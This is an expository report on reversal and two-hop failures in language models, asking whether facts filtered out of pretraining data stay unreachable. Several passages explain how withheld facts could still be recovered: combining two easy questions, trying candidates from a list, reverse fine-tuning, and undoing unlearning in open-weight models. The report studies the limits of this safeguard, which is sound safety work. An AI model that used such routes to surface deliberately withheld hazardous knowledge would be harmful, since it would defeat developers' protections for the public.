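# Reversal and two-hop failures in language models, and whether withheld knowledge stays out of reach

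## Withheld facts and what the remaining data still implies

Reversal failures and two-hop failures are two ways language models miss simple consequences of text they have learned. In a reversal failure, also called the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when a user asks about B. A two-hop question requires combining two facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Models that know both facts often answer incorrectly unless they write out the steps. These failures may help developers who keep dangerous facts out of a model's training data. In theory, that precaution fails whenever the rest of the data implies the missing fact, but it may still work if models cannot work out the implication.

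### How a model gets a fact from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. One run of the input through the model's layers, which yields one token, is a forward pass. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

$$P_W(a, b, c, \ldots) = P_W(a) \cdot P_W(b \mid a) \cdot P_W(c \mid a, b) \cdots$$

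Here a, b and c are the first three tokens of the passage, and W stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights to lower the negative logarithm of this probability on real text. This quantity, called the loss, is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*). Pretraining is the long main run of such training, and fine-tuning is a shorter run afterwards on a smaller set of text.

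Training on the sentence "Teo works in Lisbon" has a fairly narrow direct effect, which is to raise the probability of "Lisbon" after "Teo works in". The model may or may not be able to use the fact in other settings. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish memorisation, which is remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", from knowledge, which is the same information independent of its wording. They trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes, and tested them on wordings that the models had not seen for that person. The models first learned how common each attribute was overall. Their progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and they began to link particular attributes to particular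 names only after that.

How well a model learns a fact depends a good deal on how often the training text repeats it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers added invented facts to the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Earlier work described in *Facts in Stats* (2025) suggests that this happens because a model learns a fact through many small updates, which fade unless the text keeps repeating it.

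Varied wording also helps under some conditions. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating one source text helped for about 20 exposures before performance fell sharply, while paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40. The benefit appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models fine-tuned on one repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because they often had roughly the right answer but could not use it precisely. Training on varied examples cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. But those examples included some of the fact's implications, so whoever prepared the training text had already done some of the inference.

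A model can therefore hold a fact without being able to answer questions about it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a model the Wikipedia passage in which a fact appeared, cut off just before the answer, and ask it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. The model *encodes* the fact if more than half of its gradable responses are right on either task. To *know* the fact, it must meet the same threshold on four questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. From here on, an encoded fact is one that a model can reproduce in the context in which it learned it, whether or not it can still do so when the question changes.

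### Withholding, and three sorts of fact

Withholding means keeping chosen facts out of a model's training data, usually by filtering documents. In a typical case, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a series of rule-based and machine-learning classifiers to flag documents that contain a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, then trains models on the rest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also used a classifier to remove potentially harmful text before pretraining models from scratch. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers do some basic filtering.

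Developers filter facts out of pretraining data because removing them later works badly. Anthropic points out that methods for "unlearning" a fact after pretraining can struggle to eliminate it without damaging the model's other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that an attacker can rapidly undo unlearning in these models, while filtering the pretraining data resists such attacks for longer.

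The effect of filtering out a fact depends on how the fact relates to the remaining text. A stated fact appears outright in some training document. An implied fact appears in no training document but follows from facts that do. An independent fact is one on which the rest of the data has no bearing. Zucchet and colleagues built their biographies entirely from independent facts, so a model could not derive one attribute from another and had to rely on memory to answer correctly.

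Real facts are seldom so isolated. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) observes that text that does not contain a given fact may still hold enough information for a model to answer a question about it, or to make an educated guess. A filter that scores documents one at a time cannot detect this, because an implication can depend on several documents that are each harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models surprised researchers by sometimes gaining knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data. But unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise ordinary documents, so a fact that looks inferred may have been stated in a stray sentence.

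### What the weights could contain

Information theory gives an upper limit on what can survive withholding. Let F be the withheld fact, D the retained data and W the weights that training computes from D. The entropy H(F) is the uncertainty about F in bits, and the mutual information I(F;D) = H(F) − H(F|D) is the part of that uncertainty that the data removes. The chain rule for mutual information lets one split the information that D and W together carry about F in two ways:

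$$I(F;D) + I(F;W \mid D) = I(F;W) + I(F;D \mid W)$$

Training meets F only through D, so once D is known W adds nothing, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

$$I(F;W) \le I(F;D)$$

This is the data processing inequality. It still holds when training includes random elements, such as the starting weights or the order of the documents, as long as they are unrelated to F.

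In an invented firm, each employee works in one of 100 cities, all equally likely and independent of who the employee is. The training data contains two sentences, "Mara's supervisor is Teo" and "Teo works in Lisbon". The developers withhold a third, "Mara's supervisor works in Lisbon". F is the city where Mara's supervisor works, and it carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

While both sentences stay in the data, they determine F completely, so the inequality's upper limit for the weights is the full 6.64 bits. If the developers also remove "Teo works in Lisbon", the remaining data contains the supervisor's name but nothing about the city, and the limit drops to 0. No training method or model size could then do better than a guess that is right one time in a hundred. A partial clue puts the limit between these two values. If the data places Teo in Portugal, and five of the 100 cities are Portuguese,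 log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights can hold at most 4.32 bits and the best guess is right one time in five.

The zero is a strong guarantee, but it applies only to the weights. A model that can search the web or read a document in its prompt has a source besides D, and the inequality does not limit what the model can get from that source.

The 6.64 figure is a much weaker result than it looks. Suppose a model has stored both sentences perfectly but still answers at random when a user asks where Mara's supervisor works. Its weights contain all of F as measured by mutual information, because a reader with unlimited time could extract the two sentences and join them. A second model that answers "Lisbon" every time gets the same score. Besides giving a loose upper limit, mutual information does not distinguish between holding the premises and drawing the conclusion, which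 is the difference that matters for withholding.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does register it. Their opening example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. To anyone who cannot break it they carry practically none. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set 𝒱 of predictors that the observer is able to run, and define

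$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information is how much X improves the best prediction of Y that the observer can make. If 𝒱, the set of functions the observer can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

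The quantity inside the brackets is the negative logarithm used as the training loss, so usable information can be calculated from the model's loss. In the Mara example, suppose the only predictor allowed is the model answering immediately, and average over many employees like Mara. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 100 cities has a loss of 6.64 bits, so its usable information about F is 0. A model that puts half its probability on the right city has a loss of 1 bit, so its usable information is 6.64 − 1 = 5.64 bits.

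Computation alone can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but makes the message readable. Usable information can also depend on direction, since multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard.

The main successor is epiplexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines for an observer with a limit T on computing time. The definition selects, among all programs P that run within T, the one that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)], its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The first term at that minimum is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can learn, and the second is what still looks random to it. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose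 training data. *Computational relative entropy* (2025), a related framework in quantum information theory, finds the most extreme form of the same kind of gap, in which an unlimited observer measures an infinite difference and a limited one measures none.

Finzi and colleagues also show that the direction of prediction matters. They trained a transformer to predict eight steps of a simple cellular automaton that researchers believe is hard to run backwards. The model reached the theoretical minimum loss when predicting forwards, but not when predicting backwards.

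The reversal failure is only partly analogous to this. Getting from Teo back to Mara takes a single lookup in a list, which is not hard in the cryptographic sense. If a model fails at it, the limit lies in what training builds and has little to do with computing time. Finzi and colleagues allow for such a limit in a footnote, where they suggest restricting the observer to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. That seems the right notion of a limited observer for the cases here.

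### The thesis under test

The thesis is that withholding works better in practice than the data processing inequality suggests, because models fail to compute much of what their training data implies. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact that developers had censored, using hints scattered across the remaining documents. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could make such inferences in simple settings, but judged the models of that time unlikely to do so where safety was at stake.

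Withheld facts could stay out of reach because of how models are trained. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary training gives high probability to the statements in the training data, but not necessarily to their logical consequences. The full set of these consequences is called the deductive closure, and the training loss does not explicitly reward models for learning it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that models learn what their training text makes explicit and often miss what it leaves latent. It treats reversal failures and failures to join facts as one phenomenon. It also stresses that models readily make the same inferences when the text is in the prompt, so they do not lack the logic. It notes exceptions in which models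 did draw on facts from other training documents, though usually with low accuracy.

Even if the thesis holds, the protection is weaker than that shown by the zero in the Mara example. An independent fact that the developers withheld is permanently absent from the weights, whereas an implied fact is out of reach only for a particular model answering in a particular way. A larger model, or a better method of questioning the same one, may bring it out. A user can also combine the facts themselves, learning the withheld fact through two easy questions: who Mara's supervisor is, and then where Teo works. The model's failure therefore protects only against people who do not know which facts to combine, though this may still be useful when there are hundreds of relevant facts.

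### Three routes to an implied fact

A model can infer an implied fact during training, within one forward pass, or through written steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls the first two out-of-context reasoning, because the reasoning does not appear in the text that the model reads or writes. This report uses the term out-of-context inference for drawing a conclusion from training documents that are not in the prompt.

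During training, a model may settle on the implied fact because it compactly accounts for many documents at once. The implied fact can also be written out and added to the training data. Akyürek and colleagues had a language model write out the implications of a set of documents, keep the ones that were consistent with each other, and train on the result, which raised accuracy by 3 to 26 percent across three benchmarks. Any developer who trains on machine-written text risks doing this by accident. A model with both Mara sentences in its prompt could easily write the withheld one, and the next model's training data would then state the fact unless the developer filtered the new text as well.

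A direct answer is one given without written intermediate steps. To produce one in a single forward pass, the model must do all the computation before the first token of its answer. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model must find 1989 and then Camilo José Cela without writing the year down. The unnamed middle item, here the year and in the earlier example Teo, is called the bridge entity. The fixed number of layers limits how much the model can compute in one pass, although filler tokens (text without content, such as counting) can give it more computation before it answers. A correct direct answer does not prove that the model combined the facts, because it may have used a shortcut, such as a training document that mentioned Mara and Lisbon together.

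With written steps, the model first writes "Mara's supervisor is Teo" and then, with that sentence in its context, needs only one more lookup. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and models trained to produce it at length are called reasoning models. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that each further step a model takes without outside input is another application of the data processing inequality, so longer chains cannot escape the limit. That is correct for Shannon information: if the data contains no information about Teo's city, no chain of thought will supply it. Written steps can still help, because they turn a question that needs two lookups into two questions that need one each. This raises the usable information without changing the Shannon information. Calderon and colleagues have a category for this outcome, "inference without encoding", which covers facts that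 a model fails to reproduce even in their original context but gets right when it may think first. They warn that some of these may be lucky guesses, or facts that their test for encoding missed.

### Four kinds of implied fact

How hard an implied fact is to reach depends on how it follows from the retained text.

| Kind | Retained text | Withheld fact | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | "Mara's supervisor is Teo" | Whom Teo supervises | One lookup, from the other end |
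| Joined from two facts | The same sentence and "Teo works in Lisbon" | Where Mara's supervisor works | Two lookups, the second depending on the first |
| Inferred from many observations | Hundreds of distances from Teo's office to known cities | Where Teo works | Combining many weak clues |
| Derived by long reasoning | The rules of chess | Which openings are strong | A long series of dependent steps |

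A reversed or joined fact follows from one or two sentences, so a developer who notices the connection can break it by deleting one of them. Facts inferred from many observations are harder to withhold. The evidence for inference during training is also clearest for this kind of fact. It comes from an experiment in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on distances to an unnamed city. Each distance narrows the city's possible location slightly, and the information adds up across documents, so deleting any one document changes almost nothing.

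The data processing inequality is uninformative about facts that take long reasoning to derive. The strength of a chess opening follows from the rules, so it has zero entropy for an observer who has the rules and unlimited computation, even before any data is filtered. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that started from the rules, with no human games, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learned structure in its weights. A developer who deleted every book on openings from such a system's data would withhold nothing if the system had enough computing time.

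## The reversal failure: learning "A is B" without "B is A"

A reversed fact should be the easiest implied fact for a language model to infer, since it takes only one lookup, but the models of 2023 mostly failed to do so. The reason they failed strongly affects how much protection a developer can expect from withholding knowledge.

### Three experiments from 2023

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the failure its usual name in *The Reversal Curse*. Their first experiment used invented celebrities, so that nothing a model had read in pretraining could help it. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The facts were split into three sets of 30. One set always had the name first, another always had the description first, and the third had each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers used the third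 set only for training, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases for each order its set allowed.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and then questioned it in wordings it had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, learned the description-first facts well: given the description, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. Given the name, it produced the description 0.1% of the time. For the name-first facts it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (The 50% is low partly because the marking required an exact match, which is harder to achieve for a long description than for a name.)

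A model that scores zero could still have learned something, if the right name had become more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. As far as these tests could detect, training on "A is B" did not make A more likely when the model was given B.

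The reversal failure appeared in GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, in a Llama model, and across a range of learning rates and batch sizes. Neither the paraphrases nor the facts shown in both orders prevented it. With a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored zero in the reverse direction.

When the prompt contained "A is B" and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed the facts with 100% accuracy, except that the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. Even the smallest model was therefore capable of the logic needed to reverse a fact.

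The second experiment looked for the same gap in real knowledge. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, then to name a child of each parent it had identified. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The usual summary is 79% against 33%, but these percentages have different denominators. GPT-4 answered 79% of all the parent questions correctly, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs, and it could name the child in 33% of those pairs. Because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already identified, the like-for-like drop is from 100% to 33%. Counted over all the original questions, GPT-4 answered correctly in both directions about 26% of the time. The 33% is also generous, because GPT-4 had ten tries at each question and needed to be right only once.

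This experiment is weaker evidence than the one on invented celebrities. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out personal information, which could lower its scores on questions about obscure parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and they were still much better at naming the parent than the child. But nobody outside the companies knows how often the training text put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues suspect it rarely did, and they call their conclusion tentative.

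Their third experiment used instructions instead of facts. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters learned instructions for 1,100 invented question-and-answer pairs. One version of the instructions gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. On the remaining 100 pairs, models trained on question-first instructions scored above 80%, while those trained on answer-first instructions scored below 7%. Even those few correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can pick a learned answer that suits the question.

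People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the reversal failure in language models.

### Why the learning runs one way

The explanation starts with the training loss. When a model trains on "A is B", the loss falls if B becomes more probable after A, but it doesn't depend on how probable A is after B.

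The simplest possible language model shows what follows from this. Let the model be a table Θ, with a row for each token it may just have read and a column for each token that may come next. It turns a row into probabilities in the usual way:

$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{u,v}}}{\sum_{w} e^{\Theta_{u,w}}}$$

One training step of size η on the pair "A, then B" makes these changes:

$$\Delta\Theta_{A,B} = \eta\,\bigl(1 - P(B \mid A)\bigr), \qquad \Delta\Theta_{A,v} = -\eta\,P(v \mid A) \ \text{ for every other } v$$

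Every change is in row A. Suppose there are 100 tokens and the table starts with all zeros, so each token has a 1% chance of following any other. A step with η = 1 on "Mara, then Teo" raises Teo's entry in Mara's row to 0.99 and lowers the other 99 entries to −0.01. The probability of Teo after Mara rises from 1% to about 2.7%, and further steps move it towards 100%. Teo's row still contains only zeros, so the probability of Mara after Teo stays at 1% however many times the step is repeated.

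Real models represent tokens as vectors and use the same weights for all of them, rather than keeping a separate row for each token, so a training step on one sentence could also change what the model predicts after B. Berglund and colleagues remark that it would make sense for the step to put information about A into the model's representation of B. But they call the step "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on having to predict A from B later.

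Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that this spillover is too small to matter in two simplified models. The first represents each token as a random high-dimensional vector. Training can make its loss on "A is B" arbitrarily small while its loss on the reverse stays high. The second is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, with weights that start at zero. Its probability of B given A tends to 1, while its probability of A given B stays at or below 1/M, the chance of a random guess from a vocabulary of M tokens. Both results hold even when the training data includes many other pairs in both orders.

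A proof about a one-layer model may not hold for a deep one, which might learn from pairs it sees in both orders that the relation can be reversed. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 missing reversals it never did better than random guessing.

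Developers cannot simply use a loss that treats "A is B" and "B is A" alike, because a model trained that way on "John is tall" would learn to write "tall is John". The two orders are different strings, and a model has to learn which sentences people reverse.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Berglund and colleagues had only fine-tuned their models, which left open the objection that a short run of fine-tuning may teach facts more shallowly than pretraining does. Allen-Zhu and Li's training data was biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes and each beginning with the person's name. They also trained the models on reverse questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the same questions about the other half. Even on the easiest question, which gave all six attributes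 and asked only for a first name, accuracy was close to zero. It stayed there when the training data gave each biography in five wordings with shuffled sentences, and when they used 50 times as much data and models more than five times as large. Accuracy rose only when they placed the name after some of the attributes in the biographies, which meant the question was no longer a reversal.

Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same pattern in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down the verse number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. They concluded that generative language models cannot search their knowledge in reverse unless the training data contains it in reverse. Later work on remedies suggests this conclusion is slightly too strong.

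Another possible explanation was that models do not grasp how "father" relates to "son". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families, some of which were described in both directions. For the test families, the text said only "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" then requires an inference, because no text mentions A's son, but A still comes before B, as in training. The best models got more than 95% of these questions right. Answering "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, because a training sentence states the answer, but B now comes before A. Accuracy on these questions peaked at around 50%. (It may have been well above zero because each family's sentences appeared together in shuffled order,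 so B's name sometimes came before A's.) The models did much worse when the order changed, even though they had learned what the relation means.

### Remedies that ask for A

If training on "A is B" never rewards predicting A from B, a natural remedy is to add examples that do. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues train a model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. "Mara Lind reports to Teo Silva" becomes "Teo Silva to reports Mara Lind". The backward text is rather like a second language for the model, and what the model learns from it carries over to ordinary questions.

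Names need to stay whole when the text is reversed. On a test with made-up symbols, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. A model that has learned to write "Silva Teo" apparently has trouble turning it back into "Teo Silva". Reversal that kept names intact gave 100% accuracy at every length. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order also worked, provided the segments could be at least as long as the names.

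On the invented celebrities, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0% at reversing name-first facts after ordinary fine-tuning and 99% after fine-tuning with reversed segments. Reversing description-first facts requires the model to produce a whole description from a name, and there the score rose from 4% to 70%.

The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens read in both directions. When given a parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, the ordinary model succeeded 0.9% of the time and the reverse-trained one 3.6%. With ten tries, the rates rose to 3.9% and 10.4%. The reverse-trained model did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6% against 49.4%, because half its computing went to backward text. A developer with plenty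 of data but limited computing power has some reason not to train this way.

Another approach is to hide words and have the model fill them in. Filling the blank in "___ is B" requires predicting A from B, even though the sentence keeps its original order. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on GLM, a family of models that can be trained either by next-token prediction or by filling blanks, again using the invented celebrities. With next-token prediction, GLM models with 2 and 10 billion parameters both scored 0% in reverse. With blank-filling, they scored 88% and 74% respectively. Since the models and facts were the same, the training objective must account for the difference. Lv and colleagues also altered Llama to use the words on both sides of a blank during fine-tuning, and its reverse accuracy rose by about 70 percentage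 points.

### Whether repaired models store one fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have learned a single representation of the fact or two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, find more support for separate associations. They compared BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, with a version of the next-token model Gemma that was trained with a masked copy of each passage placed before the original. Both methods worked to some degree, with BERT reaching 86.4% in reverse on the invented celebrities and Gemma reaching 45.0%.

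They then repeated the training but never blanked out A. The models still had to fill in B and the relation between the two, and could still see words on both sides of each blank. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where the test was possible. Seeing text on both sides is therefore not enough for a model to learn the reverse, and it also has to be trained to predict A.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared a model's internal state when it answers "A is…" with its state when it answers the reverse question, and found the two far apart. In BERT, the reverse of a fact was about as distant as an unrelated fact. To test whether a constant shift leads from a fact to its reverse, they trained a simple linear classifier to recognise such a shift. For Gemma, the classifier could not tell shifts to the reverse fact apart from shifts to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly confused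 reversals with other facts about the same entity. This fits a model that has stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries and has no general operation for reversing a fact. However, the distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated relationship.

Research on diffusion models seems at first to contradict this. A masked diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and can fill in the positions in any order. Such models suffer much less from the reversal failure, and the usual explanation is that they learn by filling blanks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in that explanation. Training teaches the model to fill the blank in "___ is B", but the reverse question is "B is ___", with the blank on the other side. Learning to fill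 blanks doesn't by itself explain why training on the first helps the model answer the second.

In a one-layer model, they show, the word B adds this amount to the score of A at a blank:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here Y_{A,B} measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions in the sentence. The attention weight α_{i,j} is how much the blank at position i draws on the word at position j. Learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A raises Y_{A,B}, and "B is ___" then uses the same number, as long as the blank still attends to B. One-layer diffusion models trained in only one order correctly answered between 34% and 56% of reversed queries, compared with 0% for a similar next-token model. As the theory predicts, reverse accuracy depended heavily on how the model encodes position. In one set of tests, it was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content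 and 99.8% with one that only adjusts attention according to distance.

The "shared storage" that Jeon and colleagues describe is compatible with separate entries for the two directions. The two word orders share the link from B to A. The link from A to B is another number in the same table, Y_{B,A}, which training strengthens when it hides B. A diffusion model answers in both directions because random masking sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, which trains both links. In each of these remedies, the model can get from B to A because it was trained to predict A from B.

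### The identity bridge

One remedy does not use such examples. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, keep ordinary next-token training and add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The training data still contains "Alice's husband is Bob" but no sentence in which Bob comes before Alice.

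Empty sentences can help because many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent favours some of them over others. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, it favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when the matrix has a simple, repetitive structure. A two-by-two version gives the idea. Let the columns stand for reading Alice or Bob and the rows for answering Alice or Bob, and let x be the untrained link from Bob to Alice. Without the identity sentences, training fixes only the link from Alice to Bob. With them, it also fixes the links from each name to itself:

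$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \ \text{has nuclear norm } 1 + |x|, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \ \text{has nuclear norm } \sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2} \ \text{ for } x \le 1$$

The norm on the left is smallest at x = 0, where the model has no link from Bob to Alice, and the norm on the right is smallest at x = 1, where the reverse link is as strong as the trained one. The full proof also assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which idealises what it might learn in pretraining. The proof's result differs from that of Zhu, Huang and colleagues partly because of the added sentences and partly because it treats the weights as a product of two matrices, which gives gradient descent this preference.

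The method's results vary widely with the details of the setup. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. It answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, against roughly 0% without the extra sentences. But plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The model needed the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and several repetitions of the original fact. Accuracy was nearly 100% with single-token names and about 10% with three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and rose from 12% to 55% when that setting was doubled. Some errors occurred because the model had learned to repeat the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

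Even so, the experiment shows that next-token training can teach a model a link from B to A that no training example required. Web text is unlikely to contain many sentences about the wife of Alice's husband, so this probably does not happen often by accident, but a developer could not rule it out.

### Unreachable from one side

Whether withholding works depends on what remains in a model that fails a reversed question. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

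| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce the name from the description, yet they picked it out of four options about as reliably as they picked out descriptions. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always began with a name. The options probably let a model start from each name and recall the description in the direction it learned. This also explains why, after description-first training, models answered the open question almost perfectly but did no better than chance on multiple choice. They started from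 the names there too, and could recall nothing from them. If the models had relied only on which words occurred together in training, they should have done well on multiple choice after either training order.

A model that can't recall a fact when asked one way can often give it easily when asked another way. Suppose a developer deletes every training sentence that names Teo before the people he supervises, but leaves "Mara's supervisor is Teo" in the data. A user who asks whom Teo supervises may get no useful answer, but a user with a staff list can ask who supervises each employee. A model that writes before it answers may be able to go through the candidates itself. The reversal failure keeps the fact hidden only when nobody can list the likely answers or the list is too long to try.

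It also protects mainly rare facts. Golovneva and colleagues note that internet text probably states common facts in both orders, while many other facts appear only once or twice and so in only one order. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can make these rare facts available in the other direction by asking it questions in the direction it knows, restating the answers in the opposite order and training it on the result.

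As long as "Mara's supervisor is Teo" stays in the data, the limit on what the weights can hold does not change, so the developer in this example also hasn't withheld the fact in the sense of the data processing inequality.

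## Two-hop questions about invented facts

A two-hop question takes two lookups, one more than a reversed fact. To say directly where Mara's supervisor works, a model must recall that her supervisor is Teo and then recall Teo's city, without writing anything in between.

Real facts are a poor test of this ability because nobody can search a pretraining corpus well enough to rule out shortcuts. So researchers invent facts, as Berglund and colleagues did with their fictitious celebrities.

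### Direct answers at chance

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. (The names are odd because each had to be a single token.) The first fact links the person in the question, Russ, to the bridge entity, Hay, and the second links Hay to the answer, Showing.

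They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on these triplets. For 450 triplets, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought, to encourage the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, always in separate documents. Each item had 30 paraphrases, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-answer pairs. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the 243 held-out triplets.

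All four models learned the single facts and answered the held-out questions well with a chain of thought, but their direct answers were no better than chance. GPT-4o did worse with a chain of thought than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.

The right city also did not become noticeably more likely. Balesni and colleagues compared the two open-weight models' loss on the right answers with their loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions, and the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. Berglund and colleagues had found the same for reversed facts. Ranking all the candidate cities by probability would therefore not help someone extract a withheld fact either.

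The 450 worked examples did not affect the direct answers. When Balesni and colleagues removed the chain-of-thought examples, or all the two-hop examples, direct accuracy stayed at chance and only the answers with written steps got worse.

### Whether the facts are stored in the wrong order

The failure may occur because a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order and cannot go back. Earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If "Russ is married to Hay" is in layer 20 and "Hay was born in Showing" is in layer 10, then by the time the model has found Hay, the layer that stores Hay's birthplace has already run.

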